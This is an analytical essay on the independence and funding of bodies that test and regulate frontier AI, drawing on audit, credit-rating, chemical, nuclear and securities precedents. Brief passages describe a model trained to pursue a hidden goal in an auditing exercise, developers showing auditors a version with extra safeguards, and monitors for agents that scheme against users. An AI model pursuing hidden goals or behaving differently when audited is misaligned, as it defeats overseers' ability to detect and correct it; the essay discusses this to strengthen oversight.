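### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

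For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draw up a code of practice, instead of asking a standards body. They included Yoshua Bengio and several other academics, as well as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, identifying risks, reducing risks, and companies' internal governance. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

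The Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began, and almost 1,000 organisations and people asked to take part. That group was too large to write together, so the chairs wrote the drafts and everyone else commented on them.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which civil society groups did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that this let the companies flesh out the code themselves, a complaint it takes further in *Coded for Privileged Access*. There is a reasonable case for such meetings, because only a developer can say whether a proposed test would work on its systems, and it may not want to explain why in front of its competitors. But a developer can exaggerate the cost of a test. Even with full minutes, the other participants could respond only afterwards, when the chairs might already have believed the claim.

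The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025. One change in particular angered civil society. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide that one of these does not apply.

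Companies complained that the code was too strict. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, though Google warned that it could slow down AI in Europe.

Complaints from both sides do not show that the chairs found the right balance, since each side had a reason to complain whatever the text said. Meta's refusal is more informative, because it suggests that at least one large developer expected the code to constrain it. The change in the treatment of discrimination, however, may reflect pressure from developers. The chairs may also have had good reasons for it, for example that discrimination depends more on how customers use a model than on the model itself. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that argument or the pressure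 persuaded them.

### An open group at MLCommons

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, lets non-members join its working group on AI risk and reliability. In December 2024 the group released AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the unsafe answers.

A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as a reference system, which the group built from openly available models. "Poor" means more than three times as many. Whoever picks the reference models therefore decides how safe a "Good" chatbot has to be. If the group had picked less safe models, companies' grades could have improved without any change to their products. A director asked to approve the finished benchmark would probably pay more attention to the list of hazards, which is easy to understand,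 than to the choice of reference models.

An open group makes it more likely that someone will notice and question such a choice. It also lets in experts who could not spend months getting onto a national committee. A source from a non-profit in JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

Joining the working group does not give participants a vote for MLCommons' board. MLCommons also has to keep the official prompts secret to stop developers from training models to do well on them, so most participants must trust the few people who see the prompts.

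### Loosening the companies' hold on the draft

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and several others depend on it. The AI Alliance requires its projects to be open about who leads them, how they make decisions, and where their code, data and funding come from. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, including by publishing the experts' affiliations and making consultants name their clients. The Commission refused, arguing that those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

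That is a good argument against banning company experts, but not against naming them. A Google engineer would know just as much if the public knew where they worked. The Commission also wanted to study how disclosure would affect the standards organisations' business model. These organisations earn money by selling standards, so giving away drafts may hurt their income, but publishing a list of names is unlikely to.

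In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, but these are only suggestions, so JTC 21's membership can stay secret.

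There is little evidence on how well caps on seats per company work in drafting groups. The United Nations can limit its scientific panel to two people per employer because it knows who employs each member. In JTC 21, a company that had reached its limit could get around it by hiring consultants or relying on friendly experts from a trade association. A cap would help most in a small drafting group, where a few allies can outnumber everyone else, and it would need to count consultants toward their clients' limits.

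The evidence for independent chairs is more encouraging, though thin. The code's chairs finished in less than a year, whereas JTC 21 had no approved standard almost three years after the Commission's first request. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a voluntary code can be less precise than a standard and the chairs did not need consensus. Within JTC 21, the group chaired by Small Business Standards was the first to get a draft to public enquiry, with its quality management standard, despite losing a year to the dispute over the international text. A chair without ties to large developers can evidently get a text finished, but the text will not necessarily be stricter. The code's drafts became less strict on discrimination under independent chairs.

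The EU already pays for some outside experts. On average, it gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. The money has to cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, but ECOS mostly observes, although it receives more than twice as much as ETUC. Funding evidently helps organisations take part if they care about the subject. The experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving protection for fundamental rights, which may be true, though they would be unlikely to say otherwise.

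These groups also have no vote, and more money would not change that. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, calls for more funding and for clearer governance of the technical committees.

Publishing every comment with the editor's reason for accepting or rejecting it would help people without a vote. It would also show whether one company's wording kept appearing in comments from several countries. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot check this now. Written reasons alone probably would not change many drafts, because an editor can find a reason for rejecting almost any comment. The drafters have a stronger motive to listen to the Commission, which can refuse to approve their standard.

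A more radical answer is to give the working group less to decide. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepts that leaving technical details to standards bodies has advantages, but objects to letting private organisations decide questions of fundamental rights. On this view, elected legislators or a public agency would decide how much worse hiring software may treat women than men, and the working group would only decide how to measure the difference. The EESC similarly wants standards to remain technical tools that do not regulate workers' rights.

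The two kinds of decision are hard to separate. Somebody still has to choose which applicants to compare and how large a sample is enough, and a company could use those choices to hide a bad result. But at least the drafters could not change a number fixed in law, and voters would know whom to blame for it.

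## Do industry money and control of access decide the outcome?

Even a legal limit has no effect until somebody tests models against it. Testing requires money, access to the models and people who know how to find their faults, and AI companies have most of each. They can therefore influence a safety body even without sitting on its board or in its working groups.

### Fees, access and staff

Suppose a testing body finds that a new model gives some help with cyberattacks, and its staff disagree about whether the help is serious enough to count as a failure.

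If the developer pays a fifth of the body's budget, the body's chief executive knows that several colleagues might lose their jobs if the model gets a failing grade. Nobody at the developer has to mention this. The chief executive may ask for another round of tests, which sounds careful, and the developer puts the model on sale in the meantime.

Even a testing body with plenty of money from other sources depends on developers for access to their models. Developers grant access one release at a time, so a tester who publishes a harsh report may get the next model late or not at all. This gives testers a reason to soften their wording. METR, for example, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. But when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.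 Readers cannot check whether OpenAI changed anything of substance.

The staff may also lean towards the developer. A tester who used to work for the developer will probably regard its methods as normal, and may accept an explanation for an odd result because a trusted former colleague gave it. A tester who hopes to work for the developer has a reason not to challenge it. Rules on directors' conflicts of interest don't prevent this, as the leaks from the US accounting board to KPMG showed.

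### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on fees comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

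The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under a new system in 2009 and 2010. Late in 2010, engineering colleges made surprise checks on both groups, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
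| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Routine checks | Very few | Colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

For particulates (soot and dust), auditors under the ordinary system reported that only 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a false reading was unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced this bunching but did not end it.

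Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the result. It also suggests that auditors close to an industry can still be honest, since the same people behaved differently when their pay did not depend on the client.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Part of the difference in average pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14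 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped under the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped. In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics, and it brought them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study.

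### What would carry over to AI audits

Under the White House Accord, each developer picks its own auditor by the end of December, much as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system.

A central pool with fixed fees would be easy to copy, but the researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the audited companies paid into it. The pool could lose the payments of one plant among hundreds without much damage, but not those of one of six frontier developers.

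Random assignment would work less well for frontier AI models than it did for audits in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and one that is good at testing for biological risks may be poor at testing for hacking. Drawing at random from three or four testers would still stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but each tester would soon be assigned the same developer again and might want to stay on good terms.

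A second team doing surprise checks would need access to the same version of the model, and should also test the version that customers use. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day, and a developer could similarly submit a model with extra safeguards switched on.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Two competent laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", as Nguyen and colleagues put it. One team may ask better questions and find a danger that another misses. If auditors earned more for matching the second team's results, the best auditor might earn the least.

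One promising alternative is a theoretical scheme, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This is weak evidence because only one team failed, but it suggests that limited access can make even a well-paid, honest auditor miss the problem.

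Honest audits in Gujarat also had consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Without a comparable threat, an AI developer could read an accurate audit and carry on as before.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

The largest credit-rating agencies charge the companies whose bonds they grade, and people who want developers to pay their own testers have to address that precedent.

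Strobl and Xia (2011), whose study Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods would not easily explain that pattern.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks sold in slices before the 2008 crisis. Until April 2007, 91.2% of those rated AAA, the top grade, met only the agency's own standard for AA, the grade below. Issuers paid for all these ratings, so the study cannot show how an investor-paid agency would have graded the same bundles. Some analysts may also have sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising.

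Banks and hospitals could pay for tests of the AI models they buy, which would be roughly equivalent to investor-paid ratings. Such tests would help with faults that hurt the customer, but a bank has little reason to pay for a test of whether its chatbot could help a stranger make a weapon.

### The Public Oversight Board

In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's main association, created the Public Oversight Board to supervise a system in which audit firms reviewed each other's work. The board depended on the profession it oversaw, since about 1,200 firms paid for it through their dues.

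The Public Oversight Board was formally independent, since it set its own budget and chose its own members and staff. Its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) also shows that its last chairman had been a partner at the audit firm Arthur Andersen for ten years, and its vice-chairman a partner at Price Waterhouse for six.

In early 2000 the SEC found that PricewaterhouseCoopers had more than 8,000 violations of rules on auditors and their relatives owning shares in companies the firm audits. The SEC asked the Board to examine the eight largest firms. On 3 May Brumbeloe (2000), director of the AICPA section that collected the dues, wrote to the Board that the section would not pay for these reviews until it and the Board had decided to go ahead with them and all parties had agreed on the plan. Brumbeloe did not tell the Board what to conclude, but these conditions would have given the profession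 a say in whether the reviews took place and what they covered.

The profession said in its defence that it had suspended the money only temporarily. After what the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000) calls "a storm of protest", the AICPA said it had fully restored the funding. The reviews still did not happen. The five largest firms and the SEC agreed on more limited ones, but 21 months later the Board had been unable to carry out even those. Restoring the funding was evidently not enough, presumably because the Board also needed the firms to cooperate.

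The Board's new charter, which took effect in February 2001, capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) traces the cap to the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms, and reports that the SEC's chairman saw it as a way to get the firms to accept a charter. The cap was over 50% higher than the Board's recurring costs, so it may never have forced the Board to drop anything. But in 2000, when the Board also had special studies to pay for, its budget was only about $700,000 below the later cap, and a big new investigation could have used up that difference.

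In January 2002, soon after Enron collapsed, the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new regulator. The SEC had discussed the plan with the profession but not with the Board. Three days after the announcement, the Board voted to disband, and it closed on 1 May. The plan was the immediate cause of the vote, though the Board listed the refusal to pay among its other reasons. The Board urged Congress to put its successor's funding "beyond the reach of the profession".

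### A regulator with a compulsory levy

Congress largely took that advice in July 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Under the U.S. Code's *Accounting standards* provisions, listed companies pay most of the levy that funds the board, in proportion to their market value, and brokers pay in proportion to their capital. Audit firms pay registration and annual fees, but none can threaten to withhold the board's budget. Fines go towards scholarships for accounting students, so the board does not rely on them to pay its staff.

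The law also limits personal ties. The U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* limits accountants to two of the five seats, requires all five members to work full-time, and bars them from taking money from audit firms, except fixed retirement payments. Former members may not practise before the board for a year. The board can pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector, which helps it compete for staff with the firms it inspects.

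The board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. That is 67 times its predecessor's cap, without adjusting for inflation, but the board also has far more work to do than its predecessor did.

A compulsory levy stops the industry from cutting off a regulator's money, but Congress can still do so. In 2025 the House passed a bill to end the PCAOB's levy and move the board's work into the SEC. The plan stalled when the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*). In August 2026 the board planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

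### The Council on Foreign Relations design

Nguyen and colleagues want industry money kept separate before anyone sets up an AI regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published their design in July 2026. Two of the three have worked on AI in government, Nguyen as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi as NIST's chief AI adviser.

The article divides the work into three functions with separate budgets. Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies could not fund them. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, so that different testers could compare results. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as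 the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Developers would promise funding and access in the same multi-year agreement, so they could not quietly withdraw either one. The access would cover unreleased models that a company uses internally. Companies would lend engineers to build the testing tools. Scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules would help make evaluation a career instead of "a waystation to frontier company employment".

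The article also acknowledges that a test can prove little. It proposes certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. Results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearance could pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

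This is the most complete answer so far to the problem of dependence, since it deals with fees, access and staff together. Its weakest point is the distinction between specifications and tools. In MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, for example, a chatbot's grade depends on which models the group chose for comparison. Companies that paid for a similar tool might influence what counts as safe without funding the specifications.

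Neutral funding is also hard to find. Government money would bring political pressure, and much of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology itself has long accepted donations from large technology companies. A developer that disliked the results could also bargain over access when a multi-year agreement came up for renewal.

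### Who else could pay?

Supporters of industry funding think that a body that refuses industry money will be independent but useless, because foundations have other causes to support and may not cover the salaries and computing power that testing requires. Nguyen and colleagues accept much of this, writing that industry "can fund and staff most of what is missing". But they would keep industry money out of the safety specifications, and they insist that industry cannot supply its own neutral convener.

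The argument justifies taking the companies' money, but not letting them decide each year whether to give it. Congress could impose a levy on developers, using a formula based on their revenue or the computing power they use for training that leaves nothing to negotiate. The accounting levy is an imperfect model because it spreads the cost over thousands of companies, while an AI levy would fall on very few. Those few would lobby hard against it, so it might be safer to charge large business users too.

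If no law secures a body's funding, the closest substitute is for the funder to pay several years' money into a trust in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Gifts that aren't tied to a project, like those to the Partnership on AI, give less protection because the donor can stop giving.

Testers often reach a model through the developer's own servers, so even a rich testing body may depend on the developer for computing power. An access agreement should therefore specify how many queries testers can run and how quickly, as well as which models they can use.

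### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, shows how an independent arrangement can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors, and it has had just over $10 million. The donors include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive co-founded.

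At first the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that helps groups work together on public problems, ran the AI Safety Fund through its affiliate Meridian Prime. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator". But Meridian was never wholly separate from the Forum's member companies, because its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) promised to draw on their expertise.

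In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. The Forum, an association of the largest developers, now controls grants to researchers who study those developers' products. There is no sign that the companies engineered this, but they do not seem to have looked for another independent administrator, or at least have not said that they did.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants totalling more than $5 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the winners came from over 100 proposals "through a rigorous review process", but does not name the reviewers, give the criteria or explain how the Forum handled conflicts of interest. The fund called for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, so it is unclear how much of the selection took place before the handover.

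The grants include projects that could embarrass a developer. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and FAR.AI is measuring how far attackers are ahead of models' defences. But an applicant planning a more hostile study may choose a safer topic instead, and nobody reviewing the proposals would know.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. There may not be much left, since the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says that more than $10 million has already been allocated. If the members refill the fund, they could let an outside panel choose the grants, publish the panelists' ties to developers and commit the money for several years. These changes would cost them very little compared with the grants.

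## Who can overrule or punish the body itself?

A standards body for frontier AI could approve a test that a dangerous model can pass, even if its directors are independent and its funding is secure. The directors might make a mistake or want to avoid a fight with a developer. Someone outside the body would then have to change the test or give the directors a reason to change it.

| Who can act | What they can do | Main weakness |
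|---|---|---|
| A supervising agency | Reject or rewrite a rule, or remove directors | Needs a law behind it, and may be lenient itself |
| A company appealing a penalty | Get the penalty reduced or cancelled | People harmed by leniency usually have no appeal |
| A court hearing an antitrust case | Award damages or ban an agreement | Protects competition, which may conflict with safety |
| Insurers and customers | Charge more or refuse to buy | Mostly care about their own losses |
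| Journalists and the public | Embarrass the directors | Need to see votes, minutes and reasons |

Only an agency can directly replace a weak test with a stricter one. Only the other four could overrule or punish the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because its founders intend to launch it without government oversight.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check.

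The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled any. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, 160 of which were in the programme by the end. King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity, then calculated whether the plant polluted more or less than others of its size in the same line of business.

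Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. A stricter comparison, based on companies that joined or left during the period, showed no significant difference. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had made pollution worse, but were fairly confident that it had not helped. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so an association that looked only at its members' progress could easily have declared success.

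Companies choose whether to join, which makes such comparisons difficult. A company that expects to struggle with pollution may join to get help, and the programme could then be blamed for its slow progress. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, it used pressures on the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. If New Jersey officials put pressure on one Dow plant, for instance, Dow has more reason to join, but that pressure should not directly change pollution at its Louisiana plant.

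Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The method would also mislead if Dow responded to the pressure by moving polluting work from New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

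The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year.

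A likely explanation is that an explosion stops production, injures the company's own staff and gets into the newspapers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may have used the programme to learn things they already wanted to know. An AI code without penalties might similarly help developers prevent theft of their models, but do less about harms to outsiders.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up this self-regulatory programme. Such protection was one of the programme's aims, but it could also reduce the pressure on members to improve.

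The association began requiring third-party certification in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification may have helped in ways they did not measure, but outside auditors evidently don't guarantee an improvement. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party checks and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether the programme caused the fall.

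### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power is a better example for supporters of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its board consists of INPO's own chief executive and chief executives of the companies it inspects, and 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advise them. On paper, this structure should make INPO lenient with its members.

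INPO sends about 20 people to each nuclear site roughly every two years. Some are INPO staff and the others work for rivals of the plant's operator. They spend about two weeks at the plant, and INPO gives it a confidential rating. A bad rating embarrasses the chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the plant's insurance costs. If the problems continue, INPO can take them to the operator's board.

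The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, backs INPO's authority over its members. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. An operator that ignores INPO therefore risks being shut down and losing its income.

INPO's section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) credits the industry's pursuit of excellence, with INPO's support, for substantial improvements over 45 years. The typical plant now produces more than 93% of its potential output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. INPO is not a neutral judge of its own work, but the regulator largely agrees. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying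 that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 also linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

Other factors may also explain the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered operators to write new emergency procedures. In 1983 it issued rules on reporting significant events, which it says helped everyone learn from mistakes. Operators also had money at stake. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. INPO probably made reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much.

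INPO regards confidentiality as essential, because plant staff would be less frank with inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper. The public still learns about serious problems, since operators must report them to the NRC, which posts the reports online unless they contain sensitive security information. An AI body could do the same by keeping its inspectors' ratings private while a public agency published incidents. Without the agency, outsiders would have to take the private ratings on trust.

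Other parts of INPO's approach would be harder to copy. Regulation limited competition between electricity companies when they set up INPO, but an AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its best model might lose its lead. Reactor owners must also carry liability insurance, while AI developers generally have no legal duty to insure against a disaster.

The nuclear model is also under strain. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC was also planning fewer inspections of power plants, which Nieh justified partly by pointing to the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Cutting inspections is risky because operators may take INPO less seriously if they no longer fear the NRC,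 which stands behind it.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA cannot change its rules on its own. It files each proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether it is consistent with securities law. The SEC initially has 45 days to act but can extend this to 240. If it misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

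The SEC can itself change FINRA's rules, inspect FINRA and restrict its activities. It can also hold individual directors accountable by removing, after a hearing, any who have failed without good reason to enforce the rules.

A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. An investor who thinks the punishment was too light cannot appeal. Courts have also generally protected FINRA from lawsuits over how it regulates. Appeals therefore correct overly harsh punishments much better than overly light ones. If an AI regulator copied this system, a developer could challenge a failing grade, but nobody could challenge a passing one unless the law gave that right to someone else, such as a public advocate.

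Slow approval would be another difficulty. If an agency took the full 240 days to approve a test, a body that updated its tests quarterly, as Hassabis suggests, could have two newer versions ready by then. The agency could instead approve the general method and let the body change individual questions, but developers and testers would soon disagree about which changes were minor.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

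Frazier's 2026 paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things* examines whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. Frazier takes the case for delegating power to private experts seriously, partly because other countries may trust an independent body's tests more than the US government's. But the abstract on Legal Theory Blog describes that case as "incomplete", because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers.

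The main barrier is a rule against giving government power to private people without adequate supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a later law that let coal producers propose prices but left the decision to a government commission. FINRA's rule-making resembles the second arrangement.

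More recently, in 2020, Congress gave a private authority power over doping and safety in horse racing, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as supervisor. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control, so Congress let the FTC rewrite the authority's rules. Two other appeals courts then upheld the amended law. The first court accepted the FTC's new power over the rules, but in 2024 it objected that the authority could still investigate and punish people without enough FTC supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider these cases.

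The Supreme Court wanted them to take account of a decision it had just made about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company helps run the fund and estimates how much money it needs. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises, while the Federal Communications Commission decides.

FINRA's power to punish has also been challenged in court. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington temporarily barred it from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA could not put it out of business without that review. They did not rule that FINRA was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

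These cases suggest that a private AI body could draft tests and advise an agency with little legal risk. It could probably write binding rules if the agency had real power to reject and change them. Its legal position would be much weaker if it could ban a model before the agency had reviewed the decision. But if a ban had to wait for that review, a dangerous model might stay on sale in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by requiring approval before release, or by letting the agency itself order an emergency halt.

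In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial if the SEC seeks a financial penalty. A developer facing a large fine from an AI regulator might claim the same right, though it is uncertain whether the claim would succeed.

These constitutional limits apply to power that comes from the government. A company that joins a private association can agree by contract to accept its penalties, so the Standards Authority would face little legal risk from these limits and more from antitrust law.

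### When competitors agree to slow down

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If six developers agreed to hold back their next models for three months while they improved their safeguards, customers would have to wait, and no developer would face competition from the others' new models during that time. Prosecutors could call this an agreement to limit supply, which courts often find illegal without weighing its benefits.

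AI developers who agreed to a slowdown might violate antitrust law even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and the developers would have to make more or less that claim.

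Developers take much less antitrust risk if they agree on a test and each decides alone when to release its model. Courts usually accept shared standards if the process is fair, but they have punished abuses. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipe. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust verdict against one of them.

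The standards body can also be liable. Volunteers at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, including an executive at a company that made boiler parts, helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's product was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society responsible, even though it had not approved the scheme. The ruling gives AI safety bodies reason to watch their working groups, but fear of a similar lawsuit could also discourage them from failing an unsafe model. King and Lenox suggest that antitrust rules partly explain why the chemical industry's association had so little power to punish its members.

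Developers have several kinds of protection, none of them complete:

- They can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. Customers, competitors and state governments could still sue.
- A standards body that notifies the government of its work can limit the damages it might owe. That protection does not extend to the companies taking part.
- The Defense Production Act provides a defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. A slowdown would have to fit the Act's purposes and procedures.
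- Companies may jointly ask the government to order a slowdown. If an agency then imposes one, they are obeying the law instead of an agreement among themselves.

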